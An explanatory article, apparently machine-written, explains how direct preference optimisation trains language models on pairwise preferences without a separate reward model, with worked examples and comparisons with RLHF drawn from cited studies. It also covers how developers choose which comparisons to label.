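# Direct preference optimisation without a separate reward model, and how it changes the collection of preference data

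## What are preference data, and what does a reward model do with them?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, tunes a language model on preference data, which are judgements about which of two responses is better. It is an alternative to an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Both methods need preference data, which cost money to collect, so it matters which responses developers ask people to judge. A reward model can help developers choose those responses, but DPO does not use one.

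### One comparison

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on several language models. The prompt is "Do you know who the South African president is?" Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and suggested checking a recent source. The person giving feedback preferred GPT-4's answer.

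A comparison consists of a prompt and two responses. A labeller chooses the better response, and can be a person, another language model acting as judge, or a reward model standing in for people. The dataset then records the prompt, the preferred response and the other one, but usually not the reason for the choice. For example, if the labeller chose GPT-4's answer, and it was more accurate but also longer and more cautious, any of these differences may have decided the choice.

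That prompt has a right answer, but others don't. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different model, and no answer key could settle which is better. Asking labellers to write the ideal poem would be slow, and most of them would write a worse one. Judging is easier than writing, which is the usual argument for collecting comparisons rather than demonstrations.

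Labellers could also score each response separately, but people differ in how they use a scale, and the psychologist L. L. Thurstone argued in 1927 that people compare two things more reliably than they rate one alone. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this claim with 51 practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks. A language model wrote answers at three intended levels of quality. On some tasks the lawyers compared answers in pairs, and on others they scored answers against a rubric, an expert's checklist of points to award and deduct. The mean correlation with the intended order, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.908 for rankings from the comparisons and 0.150 for rankings from the rubric scores. The median time was 1.92 minutes for a comparison and 4.73 minutes for a rubric score.

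The gap between comparisons and rubric scores is smaller than those correlations suggest. Individual comparisons favoured the better answer 66.9% of the time, and individual rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time. The better answers also tended to be longer. When the researchers reversed which answer was longer and repeated the test, they estimated that about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better answers was associated with length. Judging by length may also explain some of the speed.

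### Turning verdicts into numbers

The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, is the usual link between verdicts and scores. It assumes that every response has a hidden numerical quality, its reward r, and that the chance of a labeller preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. The difference is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 / 1.37 gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Rewards of 12 and 11 also give 73%, so comparisons can show only the differences between rewards, not their absolute levels.

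This is a strong simplification, because one number has to represent accuracy, tone, length and everything else, and the basic model treats all labellers as if they shared the same rewards. Lambert adds that people's preferences shift over time and with the framing of the question, and can even be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. A model that gives each response a single score cannot reproduce circular preferences.

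### The standard pipeline

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the version that became the template. They used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The scale of their labelling effort is now only of historical interest, but the order of the steps is still used.

Supervised fine-tuning comes first. Labellers write good responses to prompts, and training makes the language model more likely to produce such responses. InstructGPT used about 13,000 training prompts, some of which labellers also wrote. Researchers call the fine-tuned model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. They also keep a frozen copy of it, the reference policy, for later.

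The model then generates several responses to a prompt, and labellers say which they prefer. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses at a time, because a single ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts.

The reward model usually starts as a language model whose last layer developers replace with one that outputs a single number. For each labelled comparison, training reduces the loss

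−log σ(r(preferred) − r(other))

which is small when the model already gave the preferred response a clearly higher reward. With the rewards of 2 and 1 from above, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. The surprising verdict therefore pushes harder on the network.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the policy generates a response to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (for InstructGPT, proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. This step needs prompts but no new labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists this as a benefit of separating reward model training from policy training, along with being able to test the reward model before using it to train the policy.

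Left alone, this last step tends to go wrong. The reward model has seen a limited set of responses and is only trustworthy near them. A policy under pressure to raise its score can drift towards text that the reward model overrates and that people would dislike. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the reference policy, and it maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses y that the policy generates for a prompt x, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for diverging from the reference policy.

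Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy has become 20 times as likely as the reference policy to write a certain response. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is 0.3, and a reward of 2 counts as 1.7. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from the reference policy to get higher rewards, whether or not the reward model scored those responses correctly. DPO uses the same logarithm, multiplied by β, in place of a reward model's score.

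### What labels cost

The price of a preference comparison depends on whether a person or a language model labels it. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, put a human-labelled comparison at $1.30 to $1.55 and a synthetic one, where one language model writes the responses and another judges them, at one to two cents. The human figure is an estimate of the cost of repeating such a collection, based on crowdworker costs reported in 2022. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large collection for training reward models, gives a lower range of $0.10 to $0.70 per human-annotated pair and says each pair takes between ten seconds and five minutes to annotate.

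The cheap synthetic labels are not obviously worse than human ones. In helpfulness tests, Banerjee and colleagues found that synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget where they tried both. Human data overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models, but only at $13,000, more than ten times the largest synthetic budget. A language model judged these tests, though, and it agreed with two of the researchers on only 72% and 76% of the helpfulness comparisons they checked.

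Reliable prices for expert comparisons are hard to find. *ProMedical* (2026), a project on medical language models, paid licensed physicians $4 for each comparison. Each took about half an hour, including checks against a detailed rubric, so the physicians earned about $8 an hour, which is a poor guide to what doctors' time costs in most places. *JudgmentBench* provides more informative figures for lawyers. Yang and colleagues valued the lawyers' time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on where they recruited them, so a comparison of median length cost about $4 or $32. These values are imputed, however, since some of the lawyers worked for free.

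Developers do not use every label they pay for in training. Lambert says a typical contract for human data is worth around $500,000, and that much of the first batches is thrown out while the buyer and vendor work out what they want.

### Choosing what to label

If labels are expensive, it makes sense to be picky about them. Active learning is the general name for letting the current state of a model guide which examples get labelled next. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, built a loop of this sort around DPO:

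1. Draw a large random batch of prompts and have the current policy write two responses to each. These comparisons are the pool of candidates.
2. Score every candidate with an acquisition function, a rule that estimates how useful its label would be.
3. Send the highest-scoring candidates to the labeller (GPT-4, in their experiments).
4. Retrain the policy with the new labels added to the old ones, and start again.

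The loop stops when the labelling budget, the number of comparisons that can get a label, runs out. A budget of 1,000 comparisons, labelled 100 at a time, allows ten rounds. The natural control is the same loop with candidates picked at random.

In textbook active learning, the pool of unlabelled examples already exists. Here somebody has to generate the responses, and they change as the policy changes. Muldrew and colleagues also went back to the original weights in every round and retrained on everything collected so far, assuming that labels cost more than computing. That assumption is safe when a lawyer does the labelling, but it may well be false when a synthetic label costs one cent, and it could then be sensible to label the whole pool.

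### Two reasons to be unsure

Many acquisition functions select comparisons whose outcome is uncertain. But buying a label for such a comparison is worthwhile only if the uncertainty comes from too little training data, rather than from real disagreement among people.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. For example, five copies of a reward model trained on different samples of everyday chat may well rank two drafts of an indemnity clause differently. Training them on some labelled comparisons of contracts would make their rankings agree.

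Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real disagreement or noise among labellers. If half of readers prefer one goldfish poem and half prefer the other, collecting ten thousand more verdicts will only measure that even split more precisely.

The Bradley-Terry model treats labellers' choices as partly random. Even if we knew that response A had a reward of exactly 2 and response B a reward of exactly 1, two independent labellers would agree only 61% of the time (0.73 × 0.73 for both choosing A, plus 0.27 × 0.27 for both choosing B). Real agreement is not much higher. Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.6% among the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data. Some of that disagreement must come from carelessness, and some reflects differences in what people value or know. Liu and colleagues review models that use information about the labeller to predict these differences, so what counts as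 noise depends partly on what the dataset records.

A predicted probability of 50% fits both cases, so an acquisition function that chose comparisons only by their closeness to 50% would be as likely to spend money on the goldfish poems as on the indemnity clause.

### The reward model's two jobs

In the standard pipeline, the reward model scores responses while the policy trains. It can also be useful earlier, during collection, when developers can use its uncertainty about a comparison to help decide whether to pay for the label. One common rule, which Liu and colleagues list among several, is to pick the comparison with the largest variance in the reward difference. This is roughly the comparison for which the predicted difference varies most across reward models that fit the existing labels equally well.

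Scoring a response takes a single number. Choosing which comparisons to label requires an estimate of how far that number could be off. An ordinary reward model doesn't output this estimate, so developers have to add it, for instance by training several copies of the model. A team could also build a reward model only to choose comparisons and never train a policy against it. DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, so it doesn't need a reward model for scoring, but developers still have to decide what to label, using either a reward model or whatever information the policy's own probabilities provide.

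## How can a model be trained on comparisons without a reward model?

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived DPO from the older method's objective. They showed that if you know the best policy for some reward function, you can calculate the rewards, up to a constant for each prompt. A language model's probabilities can therefore replace a reward model's scores.

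### From rewards to a policy and back

The derivation starts from the objective in the previous section, in which the policy maximises average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref). Suppose for now that the policy can be any probability distribution at all. The best policy for a reward function r then has an exact formula:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The probability of a response y to a prompt x is its probability under the reference policy, π_ref(y|x), multiplied by exp(r(x, y) / β) and divided by the partition function Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over every possible response, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

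Substituting the formula into the objective shows why it is the best policy. For each prompt, the objective becomes

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy π. The second is a penalty for differing from π*, and it is zero only when π and π* are identical.

For example, a prompt might have only two possible responses, each with a 50% chance under the reference policy, and with rewards of 1 and 0. If β is 1, the best policy produces the first response 73% of the time. If β is 0.1, it produces the first response about 22,000 times as often as the second, because a smaller β reduces the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

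With real text, nobody can use this formula directly, because computing Z(x) would mean scoring every response the model could possibly write. The standard pipeline uses reinforcement learning to approach the best policy gradually instead. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is still there, and still impossible to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Subtracting one reward from the other removes it:

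r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β log(π*(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)) − β log(π*(B|x) / π_ref(B|x))

The right-hand side contains only the probabilities of two particular responses, which a language model can compute easily.

All of this concerns the best policy for a known reward function, and during training we have neither. DPO treats the current policy as if it were the best policy for some reward function, and then adjusts it until that function fits the labels. The implicit reward of a response is

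r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

It is positive if the policy is more likely than the reference policy to write the response, and negative if it is less likely. The margin of a comparison is the difference between its two implicit rewards, and the DPO loss for one labelled comparison is

−log σ(r̂(x, preferred) − r̂(x, other))

This is the reward model's loss from the previous section, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. Minimising it trains the scores and the policy at the same time, because they are now the same network.

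Rafailov and colleagues proved that writing the reward as β log(π / π_ref) doesn't restrict which rewards the method can learn, as long as the policy can be any distribution. Any reward function can be put in this form by adding a suitable constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt. The proof requires the reference policy to give every response a probability above zero.

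### One comparison, worked through

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which is usually tiny, so it is easier to work with logarithms. Here is a comparison with β set to 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues:

| | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference policy | −50 | −52 |
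| Log-probability under the policy | −48 | −55 |
| Change | +2 | −3 |
| Implicit reward (change × 0.1) | 0.2 | −0.3 |

The margin is 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62. The policy therefore predicts a 62% chance that a labeller will prefer the first response.

The policy is about 1,100 times as likely to write the first response as the second, because their log-probabilities differ by 7 and e^7 is about 1,100. The predicted preference for the first response is much weaker, because the reference policy already favoured it by a factor of about 7 and β shrinks the remaining difference in log-probability to a tenth. To predict the first response with 95% confidence, the two responses' changes in log-probability from the reference policy would have to differ by about 29 rather than 5.

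Now suppose the labeller gives a verdict. The gradient of the loss, which determines how training changes the policy's weights, is

−β × σ(r̂(other) − r̂(preferred)) × (∇ log π(preferred) − ∇ log π(other))

Here ∇ log π is the direction in which a change to the model's parameters raises a response's log-probability fastest. Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, so it pushes the preferred response's probability up and the other's down. The middle factor is the comparison's weight, which equals the probability the policy assigned to the verdict the labeller did not give. The weight is 0.38 if the labeller chooses the first response and 0.62 if the labeller chooses the second, which makes the push stronger. If the margin were 3 and the labeller chose the response the policy favoured, the weight would be only 0.05. At the start of training the policy and the reference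 policy are identical, so every margin is zero and every comparison has a weight of 0.5.

The weight also keeps training stable. Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method that raises the log-probability of preferred responses and lowers that of the others. On a summarisation task, the resulting model wrote a few words and then repeated "when" dozens of times. Without the weight, training keeps lowering the log-probability of the rejected responses, because it has no minimum.

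Training can also make the preferred response less likely, and the weight doesn't prevent this. Researchers call it likelihood displacement. Suppose that another training step lowers the log-probability of the preferred response to −49 and that of the other response to −60. The margin grows from 0.5 to 0.9, so the loss falls even though the policy has become less likely to write either response. The lost probability has to go to responses outside the pair, which may be ones that no labeller has judged.

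### What goes and what stays

DPO removes the reinforcement-learning loop as well as the reward model, leaving something close to ordinary supervised training on a fixed dataset. Developers generate two responses to each prompt from the reference policy, collect judgements of which is better, and minimise the loss. If they use a public dataset whose responses came from a model they cannot access, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the reference policy on the preferred responses, so that it gives such text a reasonable probability.

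Direct preference optimisation still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption. The policy now assigns each response one number, its implicit reward, so it cannot represent circular preferences, just as a reward model cannot. The method also still uses a reference policy and β.

With direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers lose the chance to test a reward model before training a policy against it. Basic DPO also can't learn from prompts that have no labelled responses.

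The first results suggested that training without a separate reward model worked well. Using GPT-J, a language model from 2021, Rafailov and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm. People comparing the two methods' summaries directly preferred DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO's win rate was 36% and PPO's 26%. The largest models had six billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

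Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that PPO had done badly in academic comparisons because researchers had not set it up well. Their own results support this. On introductory programming problems, a fine-tuned model solved 38.6% within five attempts. Ordinary PPO training reduced this to 18.0%, while PPO with larger batches, normalised reward signals and a slowly updated reference policy raised it to 44.4%. In a dialogue test judged by GPT-4, the tuned PPO model's responses beat the DPO model's in 42% of cases, lost in 30% and tied in the rest.

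On harder competition problems, PPO solved 22.4%, the model before either kind of training solved 15.2%, and DPO solved none. The comparison is imperfect because PPO learned from running the model's own programs against test cases, while DPO learned from correct and incorrect solutions that came with the dataset. But when Xu and colleagues ran DPO in several rounds on programs the model had written itself, it still solved only 3.2%, so the origin of the data can't fully explain the gap.

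These results come from models that are now outdated, but they show that DPO is much easier to get working and that a well-tuned reinforcement-learning setup can beat it.

### When both routes lead to the same policy

Since DPO comes from the older method's objective, it is odd that the two should differ at all. Several proofs say when they don't.

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) showed in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that, with unlimited data generated by a true reward function, DPO selects the implicit reward function whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones. It can select only from the reward functions that the policy model can express. If the true reward function is among them, DPO finds it and produces the same policy as the older method. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) similarly finds that, with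 unlimited data and perfect optimisation, both methods do equally well if the reward model can express the true rewards and the policy model can express the best policy.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved a related result in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They assumed that the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same reward functions, that training finds the best fit in both cases, and that the policy can express DPO's ideal solution. Under these conditions, training a reward model and then a policy gives the same result as DPO, because both methods fit the same data equally well using equivalent sets of functions. This holds however few comparisons there are and however little of the space of responses they cover.

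Real training doesn't meet these conditions. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) distinguishes errors caused by DPO's assumptions about preferences, by a model that is too limited, and by too little data. Circular preferences cause the first kind of error, and more data or model capacity wouldn't fix it. They don't give the older method an advantage, but limits on the policy and the data can.

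### A policy that cannot express the rewards

A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can't set each response's probability independently. Gopalan and colleagues argue that DPO is therefore normally misspecified, which in statistics means that the true answer lies outside the set of answers the model can give.

Their example has three responses, with true rewards of 2 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. The policy has a single adjustable parameter, θ, and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where each response has a one-third chance. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely, and no value of θ makes both more likely relative to C.

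Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. Labellers prefer A 73% of the time, because its reward is higher by 1. To match this, DPO has to raise θ. If β is 10, the best fit is close to θ = 0.1, and the probabilities become roughly 37% for A, 30% for B and 33% for C. The best response, B, is now the least likely, and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.97. The policy also predicts that labellers will prefer A to B 88% of the time, but they would actually do so only 27% of the time.

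Now suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between A and B. Labellers usually prefer B, DPO lowers θ to about −0.05, and the average reward rises to about 2.02. Only the choice of which responses to compare has changed, since the true rewards, the labellers and the policy are the same as before and both cases have enough labels.

The older method would not have this problem here, provided its reward model was accurate. The reward model could score each of the three responses separately, and reinforcement learning would then search for the θ with the highest average reward minus the penalty. That θ is also about −0.05, whichever pair labellers had compared most often.

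The example is deliberately extreme. Its model has one parameter, whereas a language model has billions, and the proof uses a large β, which keeps the policy close to the reference policy. The proof shows that the failure is possible but doesn't show how much it matters in practice. It is still directly relevant to collecting preference data, because adding many correct labels of one kind can make a policy worse.

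Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, also needs no reward model. It adds an extra adjustable number to the score of each response in the training data, so that the scores can fit the labels without forcing the policy to move in the wrong direction. These numbers are used only during training. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B language model on a general preference dataset and tested it on multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The difference was smaller when the training data came from the same set of questions as the test, with DPO reaching 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%.

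AuxDPO's improvement gives some support to direct methods, since the repair needs neither a second network nor reinforcement learning. But the experiments did not include the older method, so they can't show whether AuxDPO matches it. The improvement is also only indirect evidence for the theory, because extra adjustable numbers might help for other reasons.

### Responses that the data never cover

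The DPO loss depends only on the responses in the dataset, and Xu and colleagues used a small example to show what can go wrong with responses outside it. The reference policy writes A and B half the time each and never writes C. The dataset has one comparison, in which the labeller preferred A to B. The loss is as low as possible when the policy never writes B, however the remaining probability is split between A and C. A policy that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore minimises the loss, although nobody has judged C. In the older method, the KL penalty rules this policy out because the penalty is infinite when a policy writes a response that the reference policy never writes.

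The proof by Rafailov and colleagues doesn't cover this example, because it assumes that the reference policy never gives a response zero probability, and language models normally don't. If the reference policy instead writes C 1% of the time, and A and B 49.5% each, the policy that writes C 90% of the time is still a perfect solution for DPO. But with β at 0.1, the older method would produce the same policy if its reward model scored C about 0.61 higher than A and gave B a very low score. The one comparison in the dataset doesn't rule out those scores. A reward model can therefore be wrong about C too, and when β is small, a small error is enough to make the policy favour C.

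The older method has a chance to catch the problem during training. As the policy writes C more often, the reward model scores C and the KL penalty applies. If the score is sensible, the policy stops favouring C. DPO never generates C, so nothing in its training responds to the change. In a simulation with eight prompts and eight possible responses, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. Their reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO with the KL penalty gave them low probabilities.

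They found signs of the same problem in a real model. They trained Llama 2 7B on a dataset of safety and helpfulness judgements, and only 55.4% of its responses were safe after DPO, compared with 99.5% after PPO. The starting model had been trained on text quite different from the preference dataset. When the researchers first fine-tuned it on safe responses from that dataset, so that the reference policy better matched the comparisons, the DPO figure rose to 71.8%. It rose to 99.9% when they ran DPO in rounds, each time generating new responses with the latest policy and labelling them with a reward model. The model's helpfulness scores remained well below PPO's.

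### A reward model trained on the same data

The most puzzling evidence comes from a test in which training with and without a reward model should have given equal results. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts both ways and kept almost everything else the same. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned model as the policy and learned from the same human comparisons, and both methods trained the policy with the DPO loss. In one, the policy trained directly on the human comparisons. In the other, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on comparisons of the highest-ranked with the lowest-ranked.

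The second procedure was clearly better in GPT-4o's evaluation. The win rate also rose when the researchers took a policy that had finished DPO, used the reward model to label new summaries, and trained the policy again. A second pass over the original comparisons did not close the gap. The advantage stayed at around 10 to 12 percentage points when they varied the amount of human data.

This is strange because all of the reward model's information about people's preferences came from comparisons that the policy had already trained on, and generating more summaries adds no new information about people.

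The researchers tested several explanations for the reward model's advantage. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for new summaries hardly helped, which suggests that the advantage doesn't come from extra examples making training easier. The advantage also remained when every response came from one model, so exposure to responses from many different models doesn't explain it. DPO's lack of a proper KL penalty can't fully explain it either, since both procedures used the same one.

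Their preferred explanation is that recognising a good summary is easier than writing one. A reward model only has to learn what makes a summary good, whereas DPO has to learn from the same comparisons which token to write next at every point. Even if both networks could represent the same rewards, the simpler rule takes less data to learn. Reinforcement learning, or DPO on new responses that the reward model has labelled, then trains the language model to write summaries that follow that rule.

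If this explanation is right, the reward model should stop helping when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues first tested this with two-word summaries, which are hardly more difficult to write than to judge, and the gain from the reward model fell to about one percentage point. They then replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a particular human-written summary. Learning to judge by this measure requires knowing the human-written summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. With these labels, the reward model gave no improvement.

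This support is fairly strong, but it all comes from summarisation, and the researchers say only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. If their explanation is right, the advantage would also vanish with enough data, because the comparisons would eventually determine what to write in every situation. They never reached that point with the data they had.

The DPO loss produced both the better policy and the worse one. The difference came from the data, so the experiment is evidence against training once on a fixed dataset rather than against the loss. The researchers also spent a long time tuning DPO and got much higher scores for it than earlier studies had, which suggests that some published gaps between the methods are too large.

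### DPO in practice

Developers can therefore use DPO with or without a reward model. Using DPO only on a fixed dataset takes the least compute. They can also train a reward model on the same comparisons, use it to label new responses, and run DPO on those. This brings back the second network and the need to generate text, but it requires no further human labels.

Gopalan and colleagues credit DPO with letting both companies and open-source developers tune models quickly without the resources that the older method demands. Swamy and colleagues observed in early 2025 that developers at the most expensive end of the field almost always trained a reward model and then used reinforcement learning. They added that the models with the strongest reasoning at that time, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, also relied on reinforcement learning with newly generated responses. A team that can afford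 this is unlikely to choose DPO to save money on a reward model, though it may have other reasons to use it.

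## Which comparisons are informative for direct preference optimisation?

How far a label moves the policy depends partly on the comparison's weight, which is the probability the policy gave to the opposite verdict. When choosing what to label, developers can calculate a comparison's expected weight without knowing the verdict.

### The expected weight of a label

Suppose the policy predicts that a labeller will prefer the first response with probability p, while labellers really prefer it with probability q. If the labeller chooses the first response, which happens with probability q, the weight is 1 − p. If the labeller chooses the second, which happens with probability 1 − q, the weight is p. The expected weight is therefore

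q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p

When the policy has no preference, p is 0.5 and the expected weight is 0.5, whatever labellers think. Rearranging the formula makes it easy to compare other cases with this one:

0.5 − 2(p − 0.5)(q − 0.5)

The expected weight is below 0.5, the value for a tie, when the policy and most labellers favour the same response. It is above 0.5 only when the policy favours the response that most labellers reject. A comparison on which the policy is confident therefore has a larger expected weight than a tie only if labellers disagree with the policy more than half the time.

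With a margin of 3, p is about 0.95. If labellers also prefer the first response 95% of the time, the expected weight is 0.09. If they split evenly, it is 0.5, the same as for a tie. If only 40% prefer the first response, it is 0.59.

Muldrew and colleagues used the weight to argue for labelling comparisons with large margins. They reasoned that the policy's preferences are still often wrong early in training, and that a label that contradicts a confident prediction produces a large update. For this argument to hold, the policy would have to be wrong on more than half of the comparisons with large margins. Their loop also retrains from the original model in every round, which resets every weight to 0.5. A comparison regains a large weight only if the policy makes the same mistake again during retraining.

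### Large steps that lead nowhere

The weight measures the size of a step but not its direction. Suppose many people label the same comparison, a share q of them prefer the first response, and the model gives that preference probability p. Averaged over all the labels, steps towards the first response contribute a weight of q(1 − p), and steps towards the second contribute (1 − q)p. The difference is q − p.

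Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, proved a related result about each response in the data. On average, DPO raises a response's probability if the policy underestimates how often labellers prefer it to the alternatives, lowers it if the policy overestimates this, and leaves it unchanged if the policy's estimate is correct. The result doesn't account for the fact that, in a real model, changing the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others.

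| Comparison | p | q | Expected weight | Average net push (q − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two goldfish poems, policy undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two indemnity clauses, policy undecided | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Policy confident, labellers agree | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Policy confident, labellers split | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| Policy confident and usually wrong | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.59 | −0.55 |

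The poems and the clauses have the same expected weight, but labels on the poems move the policy in opposite directions, while nearly all the labels on the clauses move it in the same direction.

A mistaken verdict can also produce a large step. In the third row the policy has nothing left to learn, yet one verdict in twenty still goes against it. That verdict has a weight of 0.95 and the others 0.05 each, so the rare verdicts make up about half of the total weight. Most datasets contain only one verdict per comparison, so if it is mistaken, there are no others to offset it.

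The step also depends on how much the two responses differ, because the gradient subtracts one response's direction from the other's. If the responses are nearly identical, their directions nearly cancel, and even a weight of 0.95 produces a small step. Some selection methods therefore use these differences in direction, for instance by adding them up in an information matrix.

Finally, the weight depends on β. Suppose training has raised the first response's log-probability by 30 more than the second's. With β at 0.1, the margin is 3 and a label for the first response has a weight of 0.05. With β at 0.01, the margin is 0.3 and the weight is 0.43. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, reported that a model trained on a small dataset improved much more when β was lowered to 0.01. With that setting, 3,000 selected comparisons worked about as well as the full set, which was 20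 times larger. They attributed this to comparisons continuing to contribute to training after their margins had grown.

### What DPO does to the texts themselves

A reward model only has to rank responses, not write them, so it can learn a fine distinction from a comparison of two excellent answers or two terrible ones.

DPO learns a ranking by changing how likely the policy is to write the two answers being compared. It pushes probability away from an excellent answer when both are excellent, and may push probability towards a terrible one when both are terrible. The best comparisons for training a reward model may therefore not be the best for DPO.

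Pan and colleagues derived a formula for where the probability goes. They assumed that, for each prompt, the preferred response and the other response are independent draws from two distributions, π_w and π_l. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then proportional to

π_ref(y|x) × (π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x))^(1/β)

so a response gains probability if it appears more often as the preferred response than as the other one.

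For example, suppose β is 1 and the reference policy writes an excellent, a good, a poor and a terrible answer equally often. The excellent answer makes up 60% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones, and the good answer makes up 30% of each. The poor and terrible answers each make up 5% of the preferred responses. The poor answer makes up 40% of the rejected responses and the terrible answer 10%. After training, the policy writes the excellent answer 65% of the time. That figure is the same if the poor answer instead makes up 10% of the rejected responses and the terrible answer 40%. Pan and colleagues use this kind of case to argue that the quality of the preferred responses matters most, and that making the rejected responses worse often adds little.

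### A direct test of both uses

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared rules for choosing comparisons by using the resulting data both for DPO and for training a reward model. They took their prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and processed them in batches:

1. Thirty openly available language models from 12 families each answer every prompt.
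2. A separate reward model, made of an ensemble of small networks, predicts each answer's reward. The spread of the networks' predictions measures its uncertainty.
3. A selection rule picks two of the 30 answers.
4. A large language model, acting as labeller, scores each of the two from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness. The answer with the higher average becomes the preferred one.
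5. The ensemble trains on all the labels collected so far, and the next batch begins.

The researchers then trained two copies of Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on each finished dataset, one with DPO and the other as a new reward model. They used the ensemble only to help choose the comparisons.

InfoMax, an existing rule, picks the two answers whose comparison has the most uncertain outcome, regardless of how good they are. The researchers designed DRTS and DeltaUCB to pick answers that differ greatly in quality. DRTS draws two plausible sets of rewards from the ensemble and takes the best answer according to one and the worst according to the other. DeltaUCB makes an optimistic estimate of the chance that one answer beats another, and picks the pair with the highest estimate. DeltaQwen needs neither the ensemble nor the labeller, because it always pairs an answer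 from Qwen 3 32B with one from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B and treats the larger model's answer as the better one.

The table shows gains over the starting model, on scales from 0 to 1. The mean covers four benchmarks: GSM8K (mathematics), IFEval (following instructions), TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges open-ended answers. RewardBench 2 tests reward models.

| Selection rule | Mean gain after DPO | Gain on AlpacaEval 2 alone | Reward model's gain on RewardBench 2 |
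|---|---|---|---|
| InfoMax | +0.016 | +0.020 | +0.297 |
| Random | +0.046 | +0.077 | +0.278 |
| DeltaQwen | +0.137 | +0.316 | +0.100 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.259 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.281 | +0.339 |

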